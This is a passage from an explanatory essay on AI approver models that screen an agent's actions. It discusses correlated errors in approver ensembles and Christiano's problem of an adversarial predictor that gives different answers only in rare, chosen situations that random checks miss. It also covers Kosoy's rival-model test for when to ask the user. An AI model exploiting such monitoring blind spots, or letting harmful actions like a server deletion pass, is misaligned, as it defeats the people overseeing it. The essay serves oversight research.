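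Models may also fail to recognise when they should ask, as DeepSeek-V3 often did in Chen and colleagues' tests.

### Errors that cause no doubt

An ensemble is useful only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of five approvers misses 17% of harmful actions. If their misses were independent, all five would miss the same action about once in 7,000 harmful actions, and whenever only some of them missed one, their disagreement would trigger a question. If they all missed the same actions, they would never disagree about a harmful action, and 17% would get through. Approvers trained on similar data are probably closer to the second case, especially when the user never stated the rule they all need.

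With a single trained model, developers can't inspect the competing explanations. Christiano has posed this as an open problem about opaque predictors. A system answers many questions each day, people can give feedback on only a few, and developers must use the predictor's outputs to find the questions where feedback would be most informative.

In his example, a predictor is split evenly between a correct model of the world and an adversarial one, which gives different answers only in a few carefully chosen situations. A single human answer in one of those situations would eliminate the adversarial model, but random checks would rarely include them.

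A predictor that averaged the two models would give roughly even odds in these situations, so a simple threshold would detect them. But Christiano suspects that efficient learning systems mostly run whichever explanation currently fits best. Such a system could give a confident answer even when another explanation fits the person's past decisions just as well.

Kosoy suggested checking each prediction by training a rival model that fits the same data but gives the opposite answer, then comparing how quickly the two models train or how large their weights are. In the repository example, the rival would fit all the programmer's past decisions but block the server deletion. If it is as easy to train as the original, the past decisions don't show which answer is right, and the approver should ask the programmer. Training a new model for every action would be far too slow, so developers could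 limit the check to the few actions that would be hardest to undo.
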